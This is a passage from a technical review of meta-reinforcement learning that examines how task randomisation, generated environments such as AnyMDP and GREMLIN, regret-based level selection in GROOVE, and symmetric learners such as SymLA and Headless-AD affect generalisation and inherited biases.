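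Renaming tools trains the model to read their descriptions. The input still describes what each tool does, so the correct call remains predictable from it and the call's conditional entropy does not rise as it would if labels were permuted. In FrozenLake-Obscure, by contrast, the model has to try the actions to find out what they do. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) adds irrelevant information to an agent's observations while keeping its goals, actions and rewards unchanged. Like renaming tools, this is closer to ordinary augmentation, because it teaches the agent to ignore the added information without requiring it to learn anything new in each task.

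### Regularities that remain

Randomising one feature of the training tasks removes only the regularities in that feature. Tajdini and colleagues replaced tool names with neutral ones, such as "function_01", and added one near-duplicate tool to each training task. They then tested whether the model would choose the cheaper of two equivalent tools. With the names gone, the model had come to rely on the tools' position in the list. It chose correctly 70.8% of the time when the cheaper tool came first, but only 16.5% of the time when the more expensive one did.

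Shuffling the tools' order as well removes that cue, but others may remain. Tajdini and colleagues therefore also trained the model to give equivalent tools the same probability under two versions of the same tool list. For a 3-billion-parameter model, training on varied tool lists raised average accuracy under unfamiliar changes from 49.5% to 54.2%, and adding the consistency requirement raised it to 56.1%. They trained each version only once, so the smaller gain is less certain.

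Even the length of a lifetime can be a regularity in the training tasks. In *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network on randomly projected versions of CartPole, always with 16 attempts per lifetime. When they allowed 32 attempts, one kind still performed well, but the other, a standard recurrent network, appeared to have overfitted to the training length. The projections had varied the observations and actions but not the number of attempts. Similarly, permuting the actions in the heart-and-trap world or randomly scaling its rewards would leave hearts always worth collecting.

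Some benefits extend beyond the changes used in training. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, trained a language model on tasks with altered requests, tool lists and tool descriptions, but without failures while a tool was running, such as timeouts. The training still closed about 27% of the accuracy gap that such failures cause, perhaps because the model retried more persistently.

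### Useful structure can disappear too

In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. A random projection hides this structure by mixing all the pixels. Kirsch and colleagues argue that this loss of structure is not central to their tasks, since a fully connected network trained by gradient descent learns equally well after a random rotation of its inputs. The projection would do much more harm to image networks that rely on relations between neighbouring pixels.

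Kirsch and colleagues kept some of this information by passing the images through a network already trained to recognise photographs, then applying the random projection to its output. The transformer still trained only on MNIST, but its accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45%. A designer can therefore extract useful features before randomising, although those features carry the biases of the network that produced them.

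Tool names can also be informative. Tajdini and colleagues found that replacing them with neutral names lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in each of two models that had not trained with neutral names. Randomisation also leaves the learner with less knowledge at the start of every lifetime. If all ten labels are equally likely for any image, no learner can do better than 10% on the first one. Uniform randomisation can also prolong the plateau early in meta-training.

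### The environment underneath stays the same

A random projection that loses no information changes only how the learner sees and controls an environment. The robot's body, the effects of its movements and the rewards for success are the same in every copy. A million projected copies of the Ant environment therefore contain no new reward pattern or kind of movement.

The unchanged rewards can help a learner identify its training environment. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained networks on six simulated control tasks. They projected the observations to 12 numbers and chose new projections in each episode. The networks received no task labels, so they had to infer the environment from its rewards and disguised dynamics. A network could do this by learning something general about control or by recognising one of the six reward patterns.

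Without further training, the better network performed well on some of five held-out tasks. It failed to swing up a pendulum, a task whose observations, actions and rewards all differed from those in training. Random projections had prepared it for unfamiliar combinations of observations and actions, but could not expose it to the pendulum's dynamics or rewards.

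## Generating and selecting new tasks

To train a learner on new dynamics and rewards, a designer needs new environments. A program can generate large numbers of environments, but many will teach the learner little, so the designer also needs a way to choose among them. Both the generator and the selection rule can introduce regularities that the learner may inherit.

### How AnyMDP builds a task

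Wang and colleagues built OmniRL and generated its training tasks with a program called AnyMDP. The program draws the whole decision problem at random: the effect of each action in each state, the rewards, the starting states, the states that end an episode and the maximum episode length. Designers often make only small random changes to the dynamics or rewards of an existing environment. An AnyMDP task with only one state is a multi-armed bandit problem.

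The simplest way to generate tasks would be to draw every transition probability and reward from a Gaussian or uniform distribution. Wang and colleagues found that this gives tasks a simplistic structure, probably because almost every state leads directly to almost every other. In a task with 16 states, a learner acting at random soon visits them all, and no choice has lasting consequences. The learner can do well by picking the action with the best immediate reward, so it has little need to plan.

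Wang and colleagues therefore set a requirement. A random policy must have some chance of reaching the most valuable states, but that chance must fall at least exponentially as the number of states grows. The program works as follows:

1. It arranges the states in a random order, from low value to high value, and takes the starting states from the low end.
2. It limits how far one step can move the learner up the order, to at most a quarter of the states. This is called a banded transition kernel, because the possible moves form a band in the table of transitions.
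3. It makes setbacks common. In the upper part of the order, a random policy moves backwards more than half of the time, although it always has a small chance of reaching the next state up.
4. It gives each action its own random weights, so that some actions make progress more likely than others.

For example, suppose a random policy in a chain of 16 states moves one state forward with probability 1/3 and one state back with probability 2/3. It visits each state half as often as the one before, so it visits the last state about 1/32,768 as often as the first. A learner can reach the last state in a reasonable time only by finding out which actions make progress and repeating them.

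Wang and colleagues prove a similar decline for their own transitions:

$$C_1\,\epsilon^{\,j-b} < p(s_j) < C_2\,(1-\delta)^{\,j-b}$$

Here *p(s<sub>j</sub>)* is the share of time a random policy spends in the *j*-th state, ε is the minimum chance of progress, δ is between 0 and 1, and *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are constants. The bound applies only to states beyond position *b*, which can be the twelfth of 16 states under the recommended settings. The proof also requires backward moves to outweigh the longest forward jumps. If a jump can cover four states, backward moves must have a probability above 80%. Wang and colleagues found a probability of 50% sufficient in practice, so the proof does not cover all the settings they recommend.

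The rewards have a matching structure. The average reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′* is

$$\mu(s,a,s') = r_1(s,a) + r_2(s') + v(s) - v(s')$$

The first term is random for each state and action. The second never decreases along the order, so it gives later states at least as much reward as earlier ones. The function *v* assigns a random number to each state. The differences in *v* between successive states can make a single reward misleading, so a learner that pursues only immediate reward will often choose badly. Over an episode these differences cancel out, except for the values at the first and last states.

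Finally, the program discards tasks in which no state is worth clearly more than the best starting state, and tasks in which the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in a few states. In a comparison using Q-learning, the finished tasks were harder than purely Gaussian ones, and harder than tasks with banded transitions but Gaussian rewards. But harder tasks are not necessarily better for meta-training. To show that they are, Wang and colleagues would have had to meta-train learners on each kind of task and compare how well the learners transfer.

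### The generator's own regularities

Wang and colleagues accept that any sampling method introduces some bias. In AnyMDP tasks, the learner starts among low-value states, progresses in limited steps, and has difficulty reaching valuable states. A learner trained on these tasks could learn to treat a rarely visited state as promising before receiving any reward there.

Assuming that rarely visited states are more valuable would help a learner in many environments designed by people. Wang and colleagues sorted the states of FrozenLake, a pendulum task and several dark rooms by how often a random policy visits them, and found that the rarer states tended to be more valuable. They take this as a sign that AnyMDP's tasks are comparable in quality to human-designed ones. But because these environments share the pattern, they cannot be used to test whether a learner relies on it. A better test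 would be an environment where the best states are easy to reach and the rarely visited ones are the worst.

### OmniRL outside its generator

The program has access to each task's dynamics and rewards, so it can calculate the optimal action in every state. OmniRL learned to predict these actions from 512,000 sequences of recorded experience, each 12,000 steps long. Each task had five actions and between 16 and 128 states.

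Wang and colleagues then froze its weights and tested it in environments it had not seen in training. The table gives each method's best score within 10,000 episodes, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the optimal policy scores 100%. The number of steps needed to reach that score is in brackets. Q-learning here includes an exploration bonus, and PPO is the hand-designed method mentioned earlier.

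| Environment | OmniRL | Q-learning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-armed slot machines | 82.5% (103) | 92.1% (100) | 95.6% (1,200) |
| CliffWalking | 100% (3,000) | 100% (3,100) | 95.9% (99,300) |
| FrozenLake, not slippery | 99.8% (300) | 95.3% (23,600) | 96.8% (18,200) |
| FrozenLake, slippery | 79.5% (7,700) | 96% (208,000) | 95.6% (73,600) |
| Dark room, 10 by 10 | 91.7% (2,800) | 89% (31,100) | 92.3% (15,700) |
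| Pendulum, gravity 1 | 90.5% (8,000) | 94.9% (22,000) | 99.3% (198,000) |
| Pendulum, gravity 9.8 | 73.4% (33,000) | 90.2% (2,000,000) | 98.3% (186,000) |
| Switch (two agents) | 80.4% (2,800) | 98% (3,800) | not reported |

OmniRL usually needed far fewer steps, but it often settled at a lower score. On the slippery lake, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, it reached the goal in about 60% of episodes, against 75% for the optimal policy. The step counts make its advantage look somewhat larger than it is, because each one measures how long a method took to reach its own best score. Q-learning may have passed 79.5% on the slippery lake long before its 208,000th step. But Wang and colleagues also gave both baselines an advantage by tuning them for each task or group of tasks.

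OmniRL's loss on the slot machines is the most surprising, since they are the simplest tasks in the table and Q-learning scored higher with about the same number of pulls. OmniRL's training tasks all had at least 16 states, so it may have learned to rely on progress through a series of states, which a slot machine does not have.

OmniRL beat Q-learning and PPO on new tasks from its own generator at every size from 16 to 128 states. With 128 states, it scored 80.2% after 36,300 steps, while Q-learning scored 73.2% after 1.8 million and PPO scored 49.0% after 1.3 million. The slippery lake has only 16 states, so its size cannot explain OmniRL's lower score there. The placement of rewards may matter, since the lake gives a reward only at the goal or a hole, while the generated tasks give rewards throughout.

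The pendulum has a different problem, which is that OmniRL can handle only discrete states and actions. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the pendulum's continuous positions and speeds into 60 classes, and the network cannot distinguish two situations in the same class even if they require different actions. They call the restriction to discrete states and actions the work's most significant limitation. They also changed the rewards of several test environments, so the transfer was not entirely automatic.

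### Three training sets for the Learned Policy Gradient

In their work on the Learned Policy Gradient, Oh et al. meta-trained update rules on three sets of the toy grid worlds and delayed-reward chains described earlier, then tested each rule on 57 Atari games. The number of games in which the trained agents outscored humans grew quickly with the number of training environments, reaching 14 with the final rule.

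Oh et al. attribute generalisation to the kinds of training environment as well as their number. They report that the delayed chains significantly improved generalisation, and suggest that a small, carefully designed set of environments might be enough to produce a general algorithm. The final rule beat A2C, a standard hand-designed method, on most of its training environments but was behind it on most Atari games, as one would expect from a rule that had partly specialised in its training tasks. Oh et al. also used two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, to choose the best rule and its settings, so Atari was not completely unseen.

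Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, point out that the three training sets differed in both the number and kind of environments. If a set with chains does better than a smaller set without them, the improvement could come from the chains or from having more environments, and three sets are too few to tell which.

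Jackson and colleagues therefore varied one factor at a time. To test the effect of the number of levels, they drew random sets of grid worlds, or levels, from a single distribution and meta-trained a Learned Policy Gradient on each set. They tested the learned update rules on four games from Min-Atar, a collection of simplified Atari games. Larger sets gave better results overall, and the correlation between set size and performance was significant in three of the four games.

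To test whether the kind of training level matters, the researchers used five grid worlds with fixed object positions that Oh et al. had hand-designed, slightly enlarging one of them. These worlds emphasise chance and rewards that depend on much earlier actions. Training on them gave better results than training on either five or 64 random levels and, in the game Asterix, better results than training on 1,024.

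Random levels seem to do badly for much the same reason as Gaussian tasks. Exploration is hard when the path to an object is long and maze-like, but randomly placed walls rarely create such a path. The result also shows that a useful training set can still be skewed. In the hand-designed worlds, rewarding objects are never more likely than harmful ones to end the episode, yet training on five of these worlds improved the rule more than training on 64 random levels did.

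### How GROOVE selects levels

Designing levels by hand does not scale, so Jackson and colleagues developed GROOVE, which searches random levels for useful ones during meta-training. It uses regret, the difference between the return a learner could have achieved on a level and the return it did achieve. For a learned rule with parameters η and a level φ, this is

$$\text{Regret}(\eta,\phi) = V_\phi(\eta^*_\phi) - V_\phi(\eta)$$

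*V* is the expected return of an agent at the end of its lifetime, after the rule has trained it, and η\* is the best possible rule for that level. Choosing levels with low returns would favour impossible ones, but these have no regret because no rule could do better on them.

The best possible rule is usually unknown. GROOVE replaces it with a hand-designed algorithm *A*, normally A2C, and trains a second agent with it on the same level. Jackson and colleagues call the resulting difference algorithmic regret:

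$$\text{Regret}^{A}(\eta,\phi) = V_\phi(A) - V_\phi(\eta)$$

Meta-training then repeats these steps, with 512 lifetimes running in parallel:

1. Start a new agent on a level. Half of the time this is a new random level, and otherwise it comes from a buffer of up to 4,000 saved levels.
2. Train the agent with the learned rule. After every five updates to the agent, calculate how the rule should change to improve the agent's return.
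3. At the end of the lifetime, compare the agent with one that A2C trained on the same level.
4. Update the buffer with this regret, so that levels with high regret stay available for replay.

Each regret estimate requires training an agent for a whole lifetime. Training a second network to design levels would need many more of these estimates, which is one reason GROOVE saves good random levels instead.

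Before testing the full system, Jackson and colleagues checked whether algorithmic regret finds useful levels. They trained one rule, used it to rank 10,000 unseen levels, and trained new rules on the highest-ranked ones. These levels gave better results on Min-Atar than either the same number of random levels or the five hand-designed worlds. The advantage over random levels shrank as the sets grew. A larger set has to include levels further down the ranking, so its average regret is lower.

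GROOVE and the ordinary Learned Policy Gradient use the same kind of update rule, so comparing them isolates the effect of selecting levels. On unseen grid worlds, the ordinary version earned less than 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE did. The two performed about equally well on the easier half of the levels. On Atari, GROOVE had the higher average score in 39 games and the lower in 17, with one tie, but both systems were still well behind the best hand-designed algorithms. The result was less clear on four Procgen games, where GROOVE won two, lost one and tied one.

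### What selection by regret favours

Algorithmic regret favours levels that A2C can solve and the learned rule cannot yet solve. The following invented levels show how this differs from true regret:

| Level | Best possible return | A2C | Learned rule | True regret | Algorithmic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C does well | 10 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but neither succeeds | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
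| Learned rule already ahead of A2C | 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| First level with rewards ten times as large | 100 | 80 | 30 | 70 | 50 |

GROOVE cannot distinguish a level that needs better exploration than A2C provides from an impossible one. It may still draw such a level at random, but does not prioritise it for replay. A level also loses priority once the learned rule outperforms A2C on it, even if the rule could still improve. Selection can therefore help a learned rule match A2C, but is less helpful for surpassing it.

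The last row shows a bias towards large rewards. Multiplying a level's rewards by ten multiplies its regret by ten without making the level more informative. A designer could reduce this effect by dividing the regret by A2C's return, if that return is positive and not too close to zero.

GROOVE's performance depends on the comparison algorithm. On Min-Atar, it did best with A2C, less well with PPO, and worse still with an agent that acted randomly or optimally. Jackson and colleagues found that PPO was weaker than A2C on grid worlds, especially difficult ones, so it identified fewer hard levels. They also note that the Learned Policy Gradient can represent A2C's update but not PPO's. The learned rule should therefore be able to solve levels that A2C can solve, while PPO may select levels that require techniques the rule cannot express.

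Comparison with an optimal policy did worse, even though it is closer to true regret. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this comparison selects artificially difficult levels because it ignores how long a policy takes to learn. For example, an optimal policy may score 10 on a level that no algorithm could solve in the training time available. Comparing with a somewhat limited algorithm is more useful because it shows what an agent can realistically learn.

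Earlier measures of regret, based on errors in an agent's value estimates, barely improved on random selection in the same tests. The best measure can also vary between environments. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a new measure for training ordinary agents, but in the box-pushing game Sokoban, an older measure did better when the system replayed saved levels.

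### Rules discovered from larger sets of games

Oh et al. predicted in 2020 that a larger set of environments might produce a general-purpose algorithm. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger attempt in *disco rl*, the project page for the Disco103 rule. They first meta-trained a rule called Disco57 on the 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of unseen games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither training set.

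Oh and colleagues report that the rules performed well in unseen environments, and that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments and with the amount of experience. But the comparison between Disco57 and Disco103 has the same weakness as the one from 2020. The larger set added 46 environments that were also of different kinds and that Oh and colleagues describe as more challenging, so the improvement cannot be credited to the number of environments alone.

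Environments added to meta-training can also no longer be used to test generalisation to unseen environments. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes Disco103 as able to match or surpass hand-designed objectives on Atari, Procgen and Crafter. Only the Crafter result is evidence of transfer to an unseen environment, because Atari and Procgen were used in meta-training.

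### Games made from random networks

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, followed the procedure behind Disco103 but replaced the human-designed games with generated ones. In each game, a neural network with random weights determines how the state changes. The state consists of 32 numbers, there are four actions, and every episode lasts 128 steps. The reward is

$$r_t = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq \pi_{\text{anchor}}(s_t)\} + \tfrac12 f(s_{t+1})$$

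The anchor is another random network, which picks one action for each state. The learner loses half a point whenever it chooses a different action. A third random network, *f*, scores the next state between −1 and 1, so departing from the anchor's choice can still raise the learner's total score if it leads to states that *f* scores higher.

Two checks remove games with simple shortcuts. First, the program rejects an anchor that picks the same action in more than 75% of sampled starting states, which limits the skew towards any one action. Second, it trains two agents on each game with a version of DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that estimates the value of each action. It keeps the game only if both agents beat the best single action and the best repeating sequence of actions. The second check is similar to auditing a task with a policy that ignores feedback.

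Gaspard chose 16 games from the first 48 that passed and meta-trained one rule on them. On three groups of these games, the rule closed between 88% and 98% of the gap between random play and DQN. On four generated games left out of training, it closed 96%. Gaspard also tested it on six human-designed tasks, using the console's memory instead of images as input for the Atari games. The table shows average returns over five agents, where "untrained" means the same rule before meta-training.

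| Task | Untrained | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN improved on the untrained rule in all six tasks, so experience in random games transferred. It did not beat DQN in any of them. The improvement was also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than agents using the untrained rule.

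Gaspard used small networks and 4 million steps per agent, far fewer than in Disco103's own Atari evaluation, so these figures are not a fair test of Disco103 at its best. Even so, the two games where it beat DQN were Qbert and Seaquest, both of which were among its training games. DQN led on Acrobot and LunarLander, which Disco103 had not been trained on.

GREMLIN's games all have four actions, a fixed length and a reward at every step. In many of them, an agent may only need to learn which action is rewarded immediately, but in Acrobot it has to build up momentum over many steps before it gets any reward. The DQN check adds another regularity, much as A2C does in GROOVE, because it keeps only games that DQN can learn quickly. Gaspard notes that this may favour DQN in the comparison on generated games.

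It is too early to tell how much this approach can achieve. Gaspard did a single meta-training run of 225 million steps, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57. The remaining gap could come from too little variety in the tasks, too little training, or both.

### Language models on unseen games

For language-model agents, researchers still mostly choose the training games by hand. ORBIT, a method from Lin and colleagues, uses five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with 512 versions of each. This training made their 8-billion-parameter model much better at mazes and Mastermind, neither of which it had practised.

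Mastermind resembles Wordle, one of the training games, because in both the player guesses a hidden sequence and receives feedback on each guess. The maze does not resemble any training game as closely. Resemblance alone does not explain the improvement on Mastermind, which also required training across several attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games made the model worse at Mastermind by the third attempt.

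In the maze, Lin and colleagues also counted how many new states the model explored after a failed first attempt. The average was 1.6 for the base model, 4.1 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.7 after ORBIT. Most of the increase therefore came from training on the games, and a smaller part came from training across attempts. The count does not measure how well the model chose new states, and ORBIT may have helped more with that.

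Larger models gained more. A 14-billion-parameter version matched the average success rate of GPT-5.2, a leading model when the work appeared in early 2026. Between 4 and 14 billion parameters, success on the third attempt improved most and success on the first improved little, as expected if larger models make better use of earlier attempts. The scores in these size comparisons are slightly inflated because Lin and colleagues reported each model at the point in training where its third-attempt score on the test games was highest.

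Lin and colleagues did not vary the set of training games, so their results do not show which games mattered or whether another set of five would have worked better. They suggest a larger and more varied set as a next step.

*Witness* (2026) trained agents on puzzle games with fixed levels and found that their improvement carried over to new layouts with the same rules. It concludes that designers can concentrate on varying the rules and need not add more levels. That goes further than the evidence, because the experiment did not compare training sets with different numbers of levels or rules. Alver and Precup's learner, by contrast, needed about 10,000 levels of Coinrun before it did as well on new levels as on its training levels. A designer should therefore test transfer to new levels before deciding that a few levels are enough.

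## Building symmetry into the learner

Randomising the training tasks removes the benefit of preferring a particular action, but the network could still store such a preference. A designer can instead choose a learner that cannot store one. If the same rule updates every part of a policy and never receives an action's number, the learner cannot come to favour action 1, even if action 1 is best in every training task.

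### Why backpropagation treats all actions alike

Backpropagation is the procedure that calculates how each weight in a network should change to lower the loss. For one layer, and leaving out nonlinear functions, Kirsch and colleagues write it as three steps:

$$x'_b=\sum_a x_a w_{ab},\qquad \delta_a=\sum_b \delta'_b w_{ab},\qquad \Delta w_{ab}=-\alpha\,x_a\,\delta'_b$$

The first step computes each output *x′<sub>b</sub>* from the inputs *x<sub>a</sub>* and the weights *w<sub>ab</sub>*. The second passes the errors δ′ at the outputs back to the inputs. The third updates each weight with step size α.

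The change in a weight depends only on the input at one end and the error at the other. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, the errors are −0.5 and 0.5, and α is 0.1. The two weights from the first input change by 0.1 and −0.1, and those from the second by 0.05 and −0.05. Swapping the inputs exchanges the rows of this matrix of changes, and swapping the outputs exchanges its columns. The order of the inputs and outputs therefore makes no difference to how well the network learns, as long as its starting weights are drawn independently from a single distribution. The same rule also works for a layer of any size, since an extra action only adds weights.

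A plain recurrent learner lacks this symmetry, because the outer loop sets each memory unit's weights separately.

Kirsch and colleagues also count MAML as symmetric, because its gradient step is ordinary backpropagation. However, the outer loop sets its starting weights, so they can be biased before the first step. This probably explains why the MAML policy explored only in the direction of its training goals.

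### Limiting what a learned rule receives

The Learned Policy Gradient keeps the symmetry by leaving out the action's identity. At each step, a recurrent network running backwards through the agent's experience receives

$$x_t=\left[\,r_t,\ d_t,\ \gamma,\ \pi(a_t\mid s_t),\ y(s_t),\ y(s_{t+1})\,\right]$$

Here *d<sub>t</sub>* marks the end of an episode, π is the probability the policy gave to the chosen action, and *y* is a list of 30 numbers that the agent predicts for each state. Meta-training determines what those numbers mean. The network returns a number π̂ and a target list ŷ, which change the agent's weights θ as follows:

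$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ \hat\pi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D\big(y(s_t)\,\|\,\hat y_t\big)$$

A positive π̂ makes the chosen action more likely, whichever action it was. The second term moves the agent's predictions towards their targets. Oh et al. write that it is hard for the rule to absorb biases because it receives nothing specific to an environment except its rewards, but they warn that it may still capture unintended ones.

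MetaGenRL, an earlier learned loss, controls robots whose actions are lists of motor commands. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives*, give the loss a summary of those commands:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} g\big(a_i,\ \pi_i(s)\big)$$

*D* is the number of motors, *a<sub>i</sub>* the recorded command for motor *i*, and π<sub>i</sub>(*s*) the command the current policy would give. The same small network *g* processes every motor, and averaging discards the order and number of motors. The loss also receives the reward, the time and estimates of future reward, but no observations.

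During meta-training, 20 agents share one loss. Each agent takes a gradient step on it, a critic estimates how the step affected the agent's return, and the outer loop adjusts the loss so that such steps raise the return more. The table gives average returns after meta-training on HalfCheetah and LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. Hopper, where the agent controls a one-legged robot, was not used in meta-training. DDPG is a hand-designed algorithm, used here with later refinements.

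| Method | HalfCheetah | LunarLander | Hopper (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | 2,552 | 258 | 2,363 |
| RL² | 2,218 | 283 | 5 |
| PPO | 1,455 | 187 | 1,894 |
| DDPG | 8,315 | 288 | 2,718 |

RL² did about as well as MetaGenRL on the training environments but failed completely on Hopper, despite having more than eight times as much meta-training experience. The comparison does not isolate the effect of symmetry, because MetaGenRL trained a new agent on Hopper for a million steps, while RL² had only its memory of two episodes.

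MetaGenRL transferred less well in the other direction, from HalfCheetah and Hopper to LunarLander. After meta-training on the first two, it scored 18 on LunarLander, far below PPO, because some agents got stuck early. Adding two more training environments lowered the score to −148. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that more environments may not help because the loss receives no observations and so cannot easily distinguish one environment from another. Withholding information from the loss can therefore prevent useful specialisation as well as harmful bias.

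### How SymLA works

SymLA gives a black-box learner the symmetries of backpropagation without learning by backpropagation. It replaces every weight in a layer with a small recurrent network. A task with four observations and two actions needs eight of these networks, arranged in four rows and two columns. All eight share the parameters θ, but each has its own memory *h<sub>ab</sub>*, usually of 16 numbers.

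At each step in the environment:

1. Every network in row *a* receives observation *a*. Every network in column *b* receives a 1 if the last action was *b* and a 0 otherwise. All of them receive the last reward.
2. Each network updates its memory from these inputs and the messages for its row and column:

$$h_{ab}\leftarrow f_\theta\big(h_{ab},\ o_a,\ a_b,\ r,\ \overrightarrow{m}_b,\ \overleftarrow{m}_a\big)$$

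3. The networks send new messages in both directions. Each column adds up its forward messages, and each row its backward messages:

$$\overrightarrow{m}_b=\sum_a F_\theta(h_{ab}),\qquad \overleftarrow{m}_a=\sum_b B_\theta(h_{ab})$$

4. After a second round of updates and messages, the first number in column *b*'s forward message becomes the score for action *b*.

The messages resemble the activities and errors in backpropagation, but meta-training determines what they contain. Because θ has no separate values for different rows or columns, a skew towards arm 1 in the meta-training tasks cannot make the learner treat that arm differently.

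Kirsch and colleagues trained θ with evolution strategies, which test many randomly altered copies of the parameters and move towards those that earn more reward. This method needs no gradients through the lifetime, so longer lifetimes take no extra memory, but it needs a lot of experience. With 512 copies, ten 500-step lifetimes per copy, and 20,000 updates, one meta-training run takes about 51 billion environment steps. MetaGenRL used 12 million, although in different environments.

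### Changing the number of arms

SymLA can add an arm by adding a column, with no new parameters. The next table shows total regret over 100 pulls when each arm's payout rate is random. The last row is the expected regret from choosing arms at random.

| Arms in training | 2 arms | 8 arms | 10 arms | 12 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 10 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
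| 12 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Random choice | 17 | 39 | 41 | 42 |

A learner trained on eight arms did as well on twelve arms as one trained on twelve. The learner trained on two arms failed on machines with more arms, and Kirsch and colleagues infer that it had found a solution specialised to two arms. The failure is clear, although the three large losses reported for this learner cannot be right as stated, since a learner cannot lose more than 100 in 100 pulls that each pay 0 or 1.

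Transfer to fewer arms was also poor. When tested on two arms, the learner trained on twelve lost slightly more than random choice would. So although the architecture can run with any number of arms, the learning strategy can still depend on the number used in training.

### Swapped objects and a new environment

SymLA succeeded when hearts and traps exchanged rewards because of the same symmetry. Swapping the rewards is equivalent to swapping the image layers that show the two objects, and SymLA treats all input orders alike. The symmetry also makes SymLA learn more slowly at first in the original world. Kirsch and colleagues expect a truly general algorithm to catch up with the recurrent network there eventually, but they did not run lifetimes long enough to show this.

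Their most demanding test moved the learners from a grid world to CartPole. The grid world rewarded each step in proportion to how much closer it brought the learner to a target, while CartPole rewarded keeping the pole upright and the cart centred. Unlike the recurrent network, SymLA improved within its lifetime on CartPole.

For this transfer, Kirsch and colleagues also applied a new random projection to the observations in each training lifetime, because the grid world's observations are all 0 or 1 while CartPole's vary continuously. They describe the projection as necessary, so the experiment supports combining symmetry with randomised data rather than using symmetry alone.

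SymLA also takes a lot of computation to run. If it has as many small networks as an ordinary recurrent learner has weights, each step takes about *N*² times as much computation, where *N* is the size of each memory. For *N* = 16 that is 256 times as much, although fewer small networks may be enough. Connecting every pixel of an 84-by-84 image to 18 actions would take about 127,000 small networks in a single layer.

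### Transformers without a fixed list of actions

Sinii and colleagues sought similar flexibility more efficiently with Headless-AD, a model that removes the final layer of an ordinary transformer for algorithm distillation. That layer has separate weights for each action, which fixes the number of actions and lets the network associate each output with a meaning.

At each training step, the program gives every action a new random vector. The input begins with a list of these vectors, followed by the usual history. The transformer outputs a vector *v* of its own, and the probability of action *i* depends on how similar *v* is to that action's vector *e<sub>i</sub>*:

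$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(v\cdot e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(v\cdot e_j)}$$

Since the vectors change during training, the network has to learn from the history what each vector does. Sinii and colleagues trained it on slot machines with 4 to 20 arms and tested it on up to 50. On a scale where random play scores 0 and Thompson sampling scores 1, it scored 0.97 with 20 arms and 1.02 with 50. Without the opening list, the score with 50 arms fell to 0.55.

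Headless-AD also nearly matched Thompson sampling when a 95% skew towards odd-numbered arms was reversed. This is weaker evidence for the architecture than it seems, because Laskin and colleagues' ordinary transformer had coped with a similar reversal. The dark room results are more convincing. Headless-AD kept its performance when the actions were reordered, replaced or increased from 50 to 125, whereas reordering or replacing them had harmed the ordinary transformer.

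Headless-AD relies partly on symmetry and partly on randomised data. Unlike SymLA, it may not be exactly invariant to the order of the actions, because a transformer can use an action's position in the opening list. Shuffling the list could prevent this. The number of actions also has a practical limit, because Headless-AD works best when the action vectors are orthogonal, and a 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 such vectors.

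Some recent systems build symmetry only into the part of the network that encodes observations. The agent in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives a list of objects, processes them with a transformer and averages the results, so their order cannot affect its choice. Agents without such an encoder failed when the objects were shuffled. This agent need not relearn anything after a shuffle, because each object's description moves with the object. SymLA's inputs carry no such description, so SymLA has to learn what each input means.

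### Biases that survive relabelling

A rule can treat every action alike and still be biased. For example, the fixed reward threshold of 0.5 is the same for every arm, so SymLA could learn it too. Exploring for exactly 20 pulls and repeating the last action are also compatible with permutation invariance.

Disco103, the large-scale successor to the Learned Policy Gradient, shows such limits in practice. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested it on Catch, a simple paddle-and-ball game, with the rewards multiplied by different amounts. With multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000, Disco103 got at least 80% of the way from random play to the best possible score. In a longer version of the game, the usable range shrank from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand.

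Much of Disco103's tolerance depends on its recurrent memory, which lasts for the agent's whole lifetime. When Luo reset the memory after every update, Disco103 no longer tolerated multipliers below 1. The memory can also carry a bias from one reward scale to another. With rewards of one thousandth the usual size, agents scored 0.90 if they began with a memory from training at the same scale, but 0.53 if the memory came from training with rewards a thousand times the usual size.

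Exploration remained a weakness too. In DeepSea, where an agent needs a long sequence of correct moves to reach the reward, Disco103 solved most runs up to a depth of 12 but not beyond. A2C and DQN had the same limit.

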